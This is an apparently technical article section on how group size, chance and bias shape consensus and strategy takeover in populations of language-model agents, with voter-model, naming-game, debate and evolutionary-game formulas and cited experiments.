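Welfare is scaled between the worst and best totals possible in each game. The population size N is 512 in every column and only the interaction group size n changes, so stronger random drift in a smaller population cannot explain why cooperation survived in groups of 4. One likely reason is the lower cost of contributing. Willis and colleagues point to another, which does involve chance. When 40 per cent of users are collective, about one in forty random groups of four consists only of collective users. Such a group does very well, and others copy its members. A group of 64 would practically never consist only of collective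 users.

These two effects are hard to separate by experiment. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 32 as the group grows from 4 to 64 would hold the return on a player's own contribution at 0.5, but it would also make full cooperation sixteen times as valuable. An analyst can, however, calculate the incentives at each size before attributing any difference to noise. A replicator equation with the payoffs for n = 4 would be wrong for n = 64 even in an infinite population.

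The programs in this experiment were also the same at every group size, so the results don't show whether a model that knew it was in a larger group would have chosen a different strategy. Some current models probably would. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could either take a safe private reward or pay to obtain a warning that another agent needed. The warning always benefited the team, but it benefited the agent that paid only if its share of the team's reward was large enough. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just too small and always paid when it was just large enough. Claude Opus 4.8 switched near the same point, though less cleanly, while Claude Fable 5 paid in 98 per cent of the cases in which doing so was against its own interest. For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, a modest increase in group size that dilutes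 each agent's share could turn full cooperation into none, and no curve fitted at the smaller size would predict the change.

### Measuring at the deployed size

It is safest to measure the response function at the size the group will have in use. For opinions, the prompt should include the full number of peers, in the format the agents will see, whether a list, a running total or a sample. For games, it should give the payoffs for that group size and state the number of players as the agents will be told it. Wording, personas, memory and temperature should also match the intended use.

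This measurement doesn't require running the real group, because the analyst can invent the peers in the prompt. For a planned group of 200 agents, 300 answers at each of nine splits take 2,700 calls. A single run of the real group with ten updates per agent takes 2,000, and it would reveal little about the states that the group did not visit. If the group will vary in size, the analyst can repeat the measurement at the smallest and largest sizes. If the two response curves differ, each size needs its own equation. If they agree, one response function will serve for the whole range, and any remaining effect of size on the opinions comes from chance.

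## Testing whether chance or bias decides which option wins

A group may settle on one option because its members share a preference for it, or by chance. The response function shows how strong the preference is, and the analyst must compare that strength with the effect of chance in a group of the relevant size. The natural baseline is a group with no preference.

### Copying without a preference

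In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions, which change only by copying: at every step, one random agent adopts the opinion of another random agent. In *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, Redner (2018) derives how such a group ends up and how long it takes to get there.

An agent is as likely to move from A to B as from B to A, so A's share, averaged over many runs, never changes. But every finite group eventually becomes unanimous, so A's share ends at either 1 or 0 in each run. The average stays constant only if A wins in a fraction of runs equal to its starting share. If 30 of 50 agents start with A, A wins 60 per cent of the time. A new opinion held by one agent spreads to the other 49 in 2 per cent of runs.

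If A starts with share x, unanimity takes on average

−N[x·ln x + (1−x)·ln(1−x)]

rounds, where a round is one update per agent. From an even split this is about 0.69N, or 35 rounds for 50 agents and 690 for 1,000. The deterministic equation is dx/dt = 0, as it was for agents copying between methods with equal payoffs, so it predicts that the group will never move.

These results assume that every agent is equally likely to copy any other. Redner also analyzes a star network, in which the outer agents copy only a central agent and the central agent copies a random outer one. The central agent's opinion wins half the time, even if everyone else starts against it. In a group of workers that all read one coordinator, counting starting opinions would therefore give the wrong odds of each opinion winning.

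### Copying with occasional independent choices

Real agents sometimes choose for themselves. *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (Kirman, 1993) added such independent choices to its model to explain why ants with two identical food sources crowded around one and, after a while, switched to the other.

Suppose that each agent copies a random member of the group at rate c and switches spontaneously to the other option at rate a. Copying alone doesn't change the average share, so the deterministic equation contains only the spontaneous switches:

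dx/dt = a(1 − 2x).

The deterministic model predicts that a group of any size will settle at an even split. In the random model, copying pushes the group toward unanimity by chance, and independent switching pulls it back. The two balance when the group size N equals c/a, where c is the copying rate and a is the rate of independent switching. At that size, every split from 0–N to N–0 is equally common in the long run. Smaller groups spend most of their time near unanimity, and larger ones stay around an even split. *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (Artime, Carro and colleagues, 2018) derives this boundary in slightly different notation.

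If agents switch spontaneously once for every 50 times they copy, a/c is 0.02 and the boundary is at 50 agents. The long-run shares of time are as follows.

| Agents | At least 90% on one option | Between 40–60 and 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 10% |
| 50 | 24% | 22% |
| 500 | below 0.1% | 62% |
| 5,000 | below 0.1% | 99% |

The equation gives the correct long-run average for every row, with each option holding half the group, but for ten agents its prediction is wrong at almost any given moment. An observer who checked the ten agents once would probably find a clear majority and might infer that the agents prefer that option. If each agent copies once per round, the group takes about 68 rounds on average to go from unanimity for one option to unanimity for the other, so a later observer could infer the opposite preference.

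*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, points out that the change from near-unanimity to an even split exists only in finite populations, so it does not appear in the infinite-population limit. *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) finds that the point where this change occurs also depends on who copies whom.

An analyst can estimate c/a from the response function. Let q be the probability that an agent picks an option that none of its peers hold. If the response rises in a straight line between the two extremes, the boundary is at 1/q − 2, so a q just under 2 per cent puts it at 50 agents. This formula doesn't work for the S-shaped curves of strong majority followers, with β above 1. Artime and colleagues show that herding can persist even in an infinite population when agents respond more than proportionally to a majority, or grow more reluctant to change the longer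 they hold an opinion.

### Adding a bias

Tanaka supplies the missing case, in which agents learn from one another and also lean slightly toward one option. In the two-label version of the model, each agent has a probability p of saying label 1. At every step, a random speaker draws L labels from its own probabilities and sends them to a random listener. If y is the share of label 1 in the message, the listener updates its probability to

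(1 − α)p + αy.

The *adaptation rate*, α, measures how much one message changes the listener. With α = 0.5 and L = 1, hearing label 1 raises an undecided listener's probability of saying label 1 from 0.5 to 0.75, even if the speaker was equally undecided. With α = 1, the message completely replaces the listener's previous belief, and the model becomes the voter model.

A sampled message equals the speaker's probability p on average, so sampling favours neither label. It only adds variance of p(1−p)/L. When every agent is at 0.5 and L = 1, one message moves the population average up or down by α/(2N). For α = 0.5, that is 3 percentage points in a group of 8, half a point in a group of 50 and 0.03 points in a group of 800.

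The bias, h, multiplies the speaker's odds of saying label 1 by exp(h). If h is small, the probability of saying it becomes approximately p + h·p(1−p). At h = 0.02, an undecided speaker says label 1 in 50.5 per cent of cases. (This h is a shift in log-odds. It equals 2β times the h of the previous section, which was in units of the lead.)

Suppose for now that all agents have about the same p. Over one round of N messages,

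- the bias raises the average by αh·p(1−p);
- chance adds a variance of α²·p(1−p)/(LN).

Let π(p) be the probability that label 1 eventually wins when the average is p. A round cannot change this probability on average, because what the group will do next is already included in it. The effects of the bias and the variance on π must therefore cancel:

αh·p(1−p)·π′ + ½·[α²·p(1−p)/(LN)]·π″ = 0.

The factor p(1−p) drops out, leaving π″ = −2Γπ′ with

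Γ = LNh/α.

Label 1 cannot win from p = 0 and has already won at p = 1, so the solution is π(p) = (1 − exp(−2Γp))/(1 − exp(−2Γ)). From an even start this simplifies to

probability that label 1 wins = 1/(1 + exp(−Γ)).

At the crossover size, α/(L|h|), Γ is 1 or −1 and the favoured label wins 73 per cent of the time. For h = 0.02, α = 0.5 and L = 1, the crossover size is 25 agents. With these values, the formula predicts that label 1 wins with probability 0.58 in a group of 8, 0.88 in a group of 50 and almost exactly 1 in a group of 800, although an individual speaker's preference is barely detectable in all three.

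Longer messages make the bias more decisive because they carry less sampling noise. If each speaker sent four labels instead of one, the crossover would fall to about 6 agents. Faster learning makes the bias less decisive because a listener with a high α gives more weight to each chance draw. The group then agrees sooner but is less likely to agree on the label the bias favours. The same formula, with Γ = wΔN/2, gives the better method's 62 per cent chance of winning in the opening example of ten copying agents. Payoffs that depend on what others do need a separate calculation.

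### Where the formula breaks down

The agents do not stay alike, because each receives different messages. Agents with p near 0 or 1 barely respond to the bias, since h·p(1−p) is close to zero, and differences between agents add to the noise. Tanaka gives an equation for how disagreement grows and shrinks. Once disagreement settles at the level this equation implies, the effective Γ falls to 1 − α + α/N times its original value.

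| Agents | Formula | Allowing for differences between agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 800 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The crossover therefore moves from 25 agents to about 50. The correction is negligible when α is small and grows with α. At α = 1 every listener becomes certain after a single message, and h no longer affects which label it says. The factor is then 1/N, which cancels the N in Γ, so chance decides the winner at any group size. The uncorrected formula would still predict a near-certain win for the favoured label among 800 agents.

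Even when a language model's memory contains only one label, the model may sometimes answer with the other. If it occasionally answers Cat when its last ten inputs were all Dog, it is making independent choices like those in Kirman's model, and the "winner" is only the label that leads at the time. The analyst can check by giving the model a memory that contains a single label and counting how often it answers with the other.

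The formula also assumes that speakers use labels in proportion to their beliefs. A sampling temperature below 1 breaks this assumption, because a speaker with 60 per cent belief in a label then says it more than 60 per cent of the time. Tanaka shows that small leads then grow systematically. This effect helps whichever label is ahead, so two equally attractive labels still win equally often.

Agents that follow majorities with β above 1 do the same thing, and for them a weak bias needs a much larger group to prevail. An early lead caused by chance attracts more followers before the bias has had time to build up. For the agents of the previous section, which see the whole group and update one at a time, the probability that the favoured option gains the first lasting majority from an even start is approximately

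Φ[(h/2)·√(N/(β − 1))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, h is again the shift in log-odds, and N(β − 1) is well above 1. With h = 0.02 and β = 1.5, the favoured option wins 54 per cent of the time among 50 agents and 66 per cent among 800. It would take about 7,000 agents to reach the 88 per cent that Tanaka's formula gives for 50. Halving the bias doubles the crossover size in Tanaka's model but quadruples it here.

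With any positive bias, the deterministic equation predicts that the favoured option always wins from an even start. That prediction can be unreliable even for groups of several hundred agents when they follow the majority strongly and the bias is weak, so an analyst needs to know β before choosing a formula.

### The experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested the model in naming games among language models. Each agent saw at most the last ten labels it had heard. The listener answered before learning the speaker's answer, and no answer earned a reward. In one experiment, 24 copies of GPT-4o chose among three meaningless five-letter strings. The copies moved toward agreement, and each string won in some runs.

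In the Dog and Cat game, Tanaka also tested group sizes between 8 and 800, and Cat's probability of winning rose gradually from mixed results in the smallest groups to consistent wins in the largest. A weak, constant bias would produce this pattern. A developer who tested only eight agents could therefore conclude from the mixed outcomes that the model had no bias, and then find that a large deployment always chose the same option.

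A second set of experiments tested how the speed of agreement depends on group size, N. With no bias, the model predicts that the first few messages create agreement at a rate proportional to 1/N², and that consensus takes a number of messages proportional to N², or a number of rounds proportional to N. Groups of 2 to 32 copies of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to both predictions. For each language model, one fitted value of α described the curves at all group sizes. In a separate test, four copies of GPT-4o sent up to four labels per message, and the rate of early agreement was roughly proportional to 1/L, as predicted, where L is the number of labels per message.

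The evidence on consensus times is weaker than the evidence on early agreement. Tanaka ran five trials at each size, stopped them after 30 rounds and timed only those that ended in agreement. The model's formula gives at least 60 rounds for 32 agents, so the limit may have excluded slow runs and made the times for larger groups look too short. Five trials are also too few to measure a winning probability, and these trials used labels chosen to be neutral. The trials support the account of how sampling noise creates agreement, but not the exact form of 1/(1 + exp(−Γ)). The Dog and Cat runs are the only direct test of the crossover with language models, and they show its direction more clearly than the point where it occurs.

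Consensus also doesn't always take N² messages. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a different naming game with 50 to 150 copies of three small open models. Each agent kept a list of words and decided whether to accept the one it heard. If it accepted, speaker and listener both dropped all their other words. The number of messages needed for consensus grew on average as N to the power 1.3 for Mistral 7B and 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, although the range of group sizes is too narrow to estimate the exponents precisely. Dropping rival words gives the more common word a systematic advantage, so the group can agree sooner than it would by chance alone.

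In one case from the same experiments, the mean-field equation predicts the wrong outcome for 150 agents. According to the equation, one of two competing words takes over only if 3r − 2s − 1 is positive, where r is the probability of accepting a word already on the list and s is the probability of accepting a new one. For Phi-3 at a temperature of 2, r was about 0.30 and s was near zero, which gives about −0.1. The equation therefore predicts that both words will survive, but the group reached full agreement. De Nobili and colleagues explain that the threshold is sharp only in an infinite population, and that the acceptance rates changed during the runs.

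### Whether agreement shows that the agents reasoned

Tanaka concludes that agreement in a population of language models is not by itself evidence of collective reasoning. This is clearly correct for the naming game, where the agents agreed even though there was nothing to reason about. A later version of the work, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adds a choice between municipal budget plans with neutral code names. It limits the analysis to near-ties, where several options are defensible and none is favoured at the start. The claim is harder to establish for questions that have a right answer.

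*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies that case. In its model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its tally. After each round, the agent adds its peers' answers to its tallies. If the agents start out alike and all see one another, the expected probability of the right answer never changes, just as the average share never changes in the voter model. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

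Agreement can be misleading when the share of agents holding each option is a martingale. Suppose five agents each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority vote on their first answers is right 68 per cent of the time. If they instead copy one another as in the voter model until they all agree, the unanimous answer is right only 60 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent. With 25 agents, the vote is right 85 per cent of the time, but the unanimous answer is still right only 60 per cent of the time. Unanimity looks more convincing than a majority vote, but the copying that produced it discards most of the information in the first answers.

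Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks, using five agents based on small models. The debating agents also voted at the end. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
| Vote without debate | 77% | 72% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 71% | 68% |

The average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round, as the martingale predicts. On questions about professional medicine, however, the Qwen agents did slightly better with debate than with a vote alone. Nor is average accuracy guaranteed to stay flat. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, reports that debate among identical agents amplified errors and often did worse on hard benchmarks than one model working alone.

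The strongest objection to extending Tanaka's claim is that right answers may be more persuasive than wrong ones. This would be a bias toward the truth, and a large group would amplify it like any other bias. Choi and colleagues created such a bias by preventing agents from changing an answer once it was correct. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68 per cent instead of 50. This method requires knowing the correct answer, but other work proposes substitutes. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate tends toward the right answer if agents give more weight to confident peers and more confident agents are more often correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar trend for agents trained to criticise the arguments they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which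 one answer that strongly fits the correct solution raises the expected accuracy of the next round.

These results don't refute the claim, because agreement looks the same whether the group is amplifying a bias toward the truth, amplifying some other bias or following a lead that arose by chance. To distinguish these cases, the analyst has to change the conditions and see whether the outcome changes. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* does this by starting groups from different average opinions and plotting the final average against the initial one. A slope near 1 means the group keeps its initial average, while a slope near 0 means it reaches about the same average wherever it starts.

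One of the questions was what percentage of the Earth's surface is water. Groups of Qwen, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 agents moved close to the correct 71 per cent from starting averages of 15 and 90, with slopes of 0.10 or less. Groups of DeepSeek or Gemini agents had slopes of about 1, so a group that started at 15 per cent stayed near that figure. The correct groups do not demonstrate collective reasoning, because their members gave about the same answer when asked alone. On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of all four models tested stayed close to their starting averages.

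Varying the initial opinions in this way separates their influence from that of the model's own beliefs. The analyst also has to repeat each starting condition to detect chance, because only chance can make identical groups reach different outcomes. If one option wins consistently, swapping the options' names between runs shows whether it wins because of its name or its content. Testing interacting agents is safer than relying on one agent's preference, because *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* found that interaction can overturn individual preferences.

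The number of runs needed depends on how often the favoured option wins. If it wins 88 per cent of the time, about a dozen runs give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from a fair coin. If it wins 58 per cent of the time, as in the example with eight agents, the same test takes about 300 runs. Mixed results from ten runs of a small group are therefore compatible with a bias that would decide every run of a large one.

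## Computing takeover probabilities in strategic games

In strategic games, unlike in the naming game, the bias toward an option usually depends on how many agents already use it. An option can be a bad choice for the first agent that tries it and a good one for the last. The replicator equation describes such a game by its resting points and the starting shares that lead to each. For a small group, the analyst should instead compute the probability that an option takes over from a given start and the long-run share of time the group spends with each option.

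### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates too. Suppose agents meet in pairs and choose between a new shared protocol, A, and an old method, B, that works whatever the partner uses. An agent using A earns 5 with another A-user and 1 with a B-user. An agent using B always earns 2. If a share x of a very large population uses A, A-users earn 1 + 4x on average, which is more than 2 only if x is above 1/4. The replicator equation therefore predicts that A dies out if its initial share is below 1/4 and takes over if it is above 1/4.

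In a group of N agents, let Δ(j) be A's average payoff minus B's when j agents use A. Each agent meets the N − 1 others equally often, so

Δ(j) = (4j − N − 3)/(N − 1).

The agents copy one another by the rule from the first section, with imitation strength w. The chance of losing an A-user in the next comparison is exp(−wΔ(j)) times the chance of gaining one. Let φ(j) be the probability that A takes over from j users. As in the previous section, a comparison cannot change this probability on average, so

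φ(j+1) − φ(j) = exp(−wΔ(j))·[φ(j) − φ(j−1)].

Each extra A-user thus raises the takeover probability by exp(−wΔ(j)) times as much as the one before. The first raises it from 0 to φ(1), and all N increases must add up to 1. The result is the exact formula for a lone A, which Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, give in the same form:

φ(1) = 1/(1 + Σₖ exp(−wS(k))), with S(k) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(k),

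where k runs from 1 to N − 1. The inner sum, S(k), is A's accumulated payoff advantage as its users increase from 1 to k. If A has been the worse choice along the way, S(k) is negative and its term in the outer sum is large, which makes a takeover less likely. The outer sum adds these terms for every number of users that A has to pass. If payoffs never differ, every term is 1 and φ(1) is 1/N, as in the voter model.

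In the stag hunt, S(k) = k(2k − N − 1)/(N − 1). For ten agents and w = 0.1, a lone A takes over with probability 0.105, slightly more than the neutral 0.100. For w = 1, the probability is 0.050. The deterministic model predicts zero in both cases. A lone A among 100 agents at w = 1 takes over about 2 times in 10 million, because A's payoff is lower than B's until A has 26 users, compared with 4 in the group of ten.

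The takeover probability from i users is the sum of the first i terms of the denominator, counting the leading 1, divided by the whole denominator. At w = 1, A has the following chances of takeover from just below and just above the predicted threshold.

| Agents | 20% start with A | 30% start with A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 42% |
| 100 | 12% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Replicator equation | 0% | 100% |

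With three A-users out of ten, the equation predicts a certain win for A, but A loses more often than it wins. When N is large, A's chance of winning rises from near 0 to near 1 along a cumulative normal curve centred on the threshold. The curve's standard deviation in A's share is 1/√(4wN), where 4 is the rate at which Δ rises with A's share. For 100 agents, that is 5 percentage points at w = 1 and 16 points at w = 0.1. If A's starting share is within about two standard deviations of the threshold, either strategy could win.

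### When a lone agent does better than chance

At w = 0.1, a lone A in the group of ten has a better chance than an agent with no payoff advantage at all, even though A is the worse choice until four agents use it. A simple rule predicts when this happens. For small w, exp(−wS(k)) is close to 1 − wS(k), so the denominator of φ(1) is close to N − wΣS(k). The takeover probability exceeds 1/N if ΣS(k) is positive. Δ(1) appears in N − 1 of the S(k), Δ(2) in N − 2 of them, and so on, so the condition is

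Σ (N − j)·Δ(j) > 0.

The weight N − j is proportional to the number of times that a group with no preference, starting from one A-user, would reach j A-users. With these weights, the average number of A-users is (N + 1)/3. In a game between pairs, Δ is linear in j, so its weighted average equals its value at j = (N + 1)/3. A single A-user is therefore more likely to take over the group than it would be by chance if A is the better choice when (N + 1)/3 agents use it.

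For large N this is the *one-third law*, which Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues proved in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004). If each option is the best reply to itself, a lone A is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone when the replicator equation's threshold for A is below 1/3. *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift* (Pfaffelhuber and Vogt, 2012) recounts an intuitive explanation, which is that an A-agent meets B-agents twice as often as other A-agents, averaged over the takeover attempt. The threshold in the stag hunt is 1/4, so A satisfies the one-third law. Under the condition for finite N, A has this advantage only in groups of more than five.

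The one-third law holds for weak imitation, and larger groups require weaker imitation. In the stag hunt, a lone A does better than chance for w up to about 0.3 in a group of 10, but only up to about 0.06 in a group of 100. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) explains why the order of the weak-imitation and large-population limits matters. The one-third law applies if imitation becomes weak before the population becomes large. If the population becomes large first, A's early disadvantage is decisive however weak imitation is.

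At a fixed w, a lone A can therefore do best at an intermediate group size. At w = 0.1, it does better than chance in groups of 6 to about 58 agents, and its gain is largest, about 12 per cent over neutral, near 25 agents. Nowak and colleagues found the same pattern for tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move, in a population of players that always defect. In very small groups, helping a competitor lowers the helper's relative payoff too much, and in very large ones the early disadvantage is too strong. With standard payoffs and weak selection, a lone tit-for-tat player does better than chance if pairs play more than 10.5 rounds on average in a group of three, 6.75 in a group of four and 3 in a large population.

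These results led Nowak and colleagues to redefine evolutionary stability for finite groups. The usual definition requires only that a few newcomers do worse than the residents. Their version also requires that a single newcomer's probability of taking over be below 1/N. In one of their examples, both options are stable by the usual definition. By the new one, only B is stable in groups of up to 12 agents, both are stable from 13 to 52, and only A is stable from 53 upwards.

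### Checking the copying rule

Wu and colleagues show that the one-third law holds for any rule based on comparing payoffs, provided that agents sometimes copy when payoffs are equal and that the copying probability changes in proportion to small payoff differences. To use the formula for φ(1) with such a rule, the analyst replaces wΔ with ln(p₊/p₋), where p₊ is the probability of copying an agent that earns Δ more and p₋ is the probability of copying one that earns Δ less. If agents copy 52 per cent of the time when the other agent earns one unit more and 48 per cent when it earns one unit less, w is 0.08. If the figures are 12 and 8 per cent, w is 0.4, because payoffs have more influence on whom these agents copy, even though they copy less often.

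The law fails if small payoff differences have almost no effect, for example when the copying probability depends on the cube of the difference. It also fails when agents copy only those that earn more. A lone A-user in the stag hunt then has no chance of taking over, because no agent would copy it and it would eventually copy a B-user. A language model that reads a table of results and always adopts the best method could behave this way, so the analyst should check how often agents copy a method with slightly worse results.

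Even the neutral probability of 1/N depends on who copies whom. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, study individuals whose offspring always replace someone of the other type. The equivalent among AI agents is one that sends messages only to agents it has not yet persuaded. With no payoff advantage, a lone "replacer" takes over a group of 10 with probability 0.22 and a group of 100 with probability about 0.08. A single ordinary agent takes over a group of ten replacers only about once in 5,000 attempts, compared with once in ten for a group of ordinary agents. An analyst who sees an option spread this way could wrongly conclude that it has a higher payoff.

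The formula also assumes a constant group size, but developers often test a few agents and then add more. Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, simulated groups that started with 100 members and grew, with newcomers joining each type in proportion to its numbers. A single A could do better than chance even when its threshold was above 1/3, and in some games it did best when the group grew at an intermediate speed. Chance can carry A past its threshold while the group is small, then becomes too weak to carry it back as the group grows. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that the one-third law may also fail when the population size fluctuates. If a deployment will grow, the analyst should simulate the growth instead of using the formula with the initial or final N.

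### Where the group spends its time in the long run

If agents occasionally try the other option, the group can move between all-A and all-B, and the time it spends at each depends on how easily a lone agent can overturn the other. The chance that a lone B takes over is 1 − φ(N−1), the last of the N increases that made up the formula. It therefore equals φ(1)·exp(−wS(N−1)). In the stag hunt S(N−1) is N − 3, so

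lone B's takeover probability = exp(−w(N − 3)) × lone A's.

For ten agents at w = 1, the two probabilities are about 0.00005 and 0.050. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014) explain in *Evolutionary multiplayer games* that these two numbers are enough when experimentation is rare, because each new attempt either dies out or takes over before the next begins. If both kinds of experiment are equally common, the share of time at all-A is 1/(1 + exp(−w(N−3))). For ten agents, that is 99.9 per cent at w = 1 and 67 per cent at w = 0.1. The replicator equation does not give these shares because it treats both unanimous states as permanent.

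For any game between pairs, let A earn a with another A and b with a B, and let B earn c with an A and d with another B. The long-run odds of all-A over all-B are then exp(E), with

E = w·[N(a + b − c − d)/2 − (a − d)].

When N is large, the sign depends on whether a + b exceeds c + d. If it does, A is *risk-dominant*, meaning that it is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either option. In a stag hunt, A is risk-dominant when the threshold is below 1/2. The risk-dominant option need not give the highest payoff when everyone chooses it. If a lone A-user in the stag hunt lost 2 instead of earning 1, a + b would be 3 and c + d would still be 4, so B would be risk-dominant. Ten agents at w = 1 would then spend more than 99.9 per cent of their time at B, where each earns 2, although each would earn 5 at A.

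Economists had reached a similar conclusion by counting mistakes. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite group that moves toward whichever option currently pays more, while each agent occasionally makes a random change. As these mistakes become rarer, the group spends nearly all its time in the states that take the most mistakes to leave, which are called *stochastically stable*. Ten agents in the stag hunt need four simultaneous mistakes to leave all-B and seven to leave all-A, so all-A is stochastically stable. Young published the same idea in 1993, and *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) summarizes the prediction that in two-option games with two stable states, the group selects the risk-dominant one.

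This is a prediction about the very long run. If each agent errs 1 per cent of the time, ten agents at all-B need four simultaneous mistakes to leave, which takes about 500,000 periods. A hundred agents need 26, which would take more than 10²⁸ periods. Copying speeds up the change, because a single experiment can spread by chance. Ten copying agents at w = 1 leave all-B after about 20 experiments on average, but a hundred still need about 5 million. As N grows, the long-run prediction becomes more one-sided but less relevant to a deployment of limited length, because a large group that starts at B will probably still be there when the deployment ends.

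The prediction also depends on mistakes being about equally likely in every state. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a result by Bergin and Lipman that suitable error rates can cause any of the stable states to be selected. In the model with simultaneous mistakes, ten agents that err 1 per cent of the time at all-B but 10 per cent at all-A would spend about four-fifths of their time at B. For language models, the analyst should therefore measure how often an agent departs from each consensus, since a complicated protocol might well produce more errors than a simple one.

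When more than two agents meet at once, the same formulas apply with a different Δ. Let a_k and b_k be the payoffs to A and B when k of the other n − 1 agents in the interaction group use A. Gokhale and Traulsen give the conditions for large populations with weak selection:

- a lone A does better than chance if Σ(n − k)·a_k > Σ(n − k)·b_k;
- a lone A is more likely to take over than a lone B if Σa_k > Σb_k.

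Both sums run from k = 0 to n − 1. Suppose A's payoff is 5 if all n agents in the interaction group use it and 1 otherwise, while B's payoff is still 2. With n = 2, this is the original stag hunt and A meets both conditions. With n = 3, a lone A is less likely to take over than by chance, but still more likely than a lone B. With n = 4, the two are equally likely to take over, and with n = 5 or more, a lone B is more likely to do so. Larger interaction groups can therefore reverse the long-run outcome even if the population size stays the same.

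### Games with a stable mixture

In a hawk-dove game, an agent does best by doing the opposite of the others. Two agents compete for a prize worth 2. A hawk takes it from a dove, and two doves share it. When two hawks fight, the winner takes the prize and the loser loses 4, so each hawk gets −1 on average. In the replicator equation, hawks and doves have the same average payoff when half the population are hawks, and the population returns to that mixture after any disturbance.

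The balance point is different in a small group because no agent plays against itself. In a group of four with two hawks, each hawk meets one hawk and two doves, while each dove meets two hawks and one dove. The hawks earn 1 on average and the doves 1/3, so payoffs are unequal at the equation's balance point. With three hawks, both types earn 0. For N agents, j of them hawks, the average hawk payoff minus the average dove payoff is (N + 2 − 2j)/(N − 1), which is zero at j = N/2 + 1.

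| Agents | Hawks at the balance point | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 100 | 51 | 51% |
| Replicator equation | – | 50% |

This correction does not come from chance, so averaging many runs would not remove it. In any game between pairs, it moves the balance point by (a − d)/(a − b − c + d) agents, whatever the group size. In the stag hunt, the shift is 3/4 of an agent, which raises the threshold for a group of ten from 25 to 32.5 per cent. The correction is easy, so an analyst should make it before adding noise to any equation.

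The larger the interaction group, the larger the population must be before the correction becomes negligible. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017) finds that the infinite-population equation is a fair approximation once the population is at least 100 times the size of the interaction group, so agents that compete in groups of five would need a population of at least 500.

In *Fixation in large populations*, Chalub and Souza (2014) study which type survives when a group of copiers eventually loses such a mixture. They find a "one-half law" for large populations under weak selection, in which the majority type in the stable mixture almost always takes over unless the mixture is very close to half and half. If the cost of fighting is 5 instead of 4, the stable mixture has 40 per cent hawks. A hundred agents at w = 1 that start from this mixture almost always end as all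 doves, and the chance that they end as all hawks is about 2 in 10 billion. In a group of ten, a lone hawk and a lone dove have exactly the same chance of taking over, because agents don't play against themselves and correcting for this offsets the doves' advantage. Chalub and Souza also show that when selection is not weak, a type that makes up nearly the whole stable mixture can still be almost certain to die out.

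These results concern the eventual winner. How long the mixture lasts is the subject of the next section.

### Twelve agents with strategies written by language models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) simulated takeovers in groups of 12 agents for GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, following a protocol by Willis and others. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and translated them into code. Each agent had one of these three attitudes and played a randomly drawn strategy with that attitude in every match. The agents reproduced through the Moran process, in which more successful agents leave more copies, until all 12 had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each condition 500 times, with three styles of prompt.

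A group of twelve that starts with four agents of each attitude would end up aggressive in 33 per cent of runs by chance alone. In matches without errors, the rate for every combination of model and prompt was lower, between 2 and 27 per cent. When eight of the twelve started out aggressive, the chance level was 67 per cent and the results ranged from 12 to 65 per cent.

The paper also reports the average payoffs, so readers can check the takeover formula. In the Moran process, the ratio of the two types' payoffs replaces exp(−wΔ). The table treats cooperative and neutral agents as one type with the cooperative agents' payoffs. "Refined" means the model criticised and rewrote its own strategies.

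| Strategies | Aggressive agents at start | Takeover by aggression, formula | Takeover by aggression, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 12 | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 12 | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 of 12 | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 of 12 | 20% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined | 4 of 12 | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined | 8 of 12 | 53% | 59% |

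In all three sets of strategies, aggressive agents earned less than cooperative ones against every type of opponent. The replicator equation therefore predicts that aggression disappears from any starting mix of the two. In the last row, aggression took over in most runs because the refined aggressive strategies earned only slightly less and eight of the twelve agents used them from the start. In a group of 120 with the same payoffs and starting shares, aggression would have about a 1 per cent chance of taking over. The simulation is good evidence that cooperation had the advantage, but its percentages apply only to groups of about twelve.

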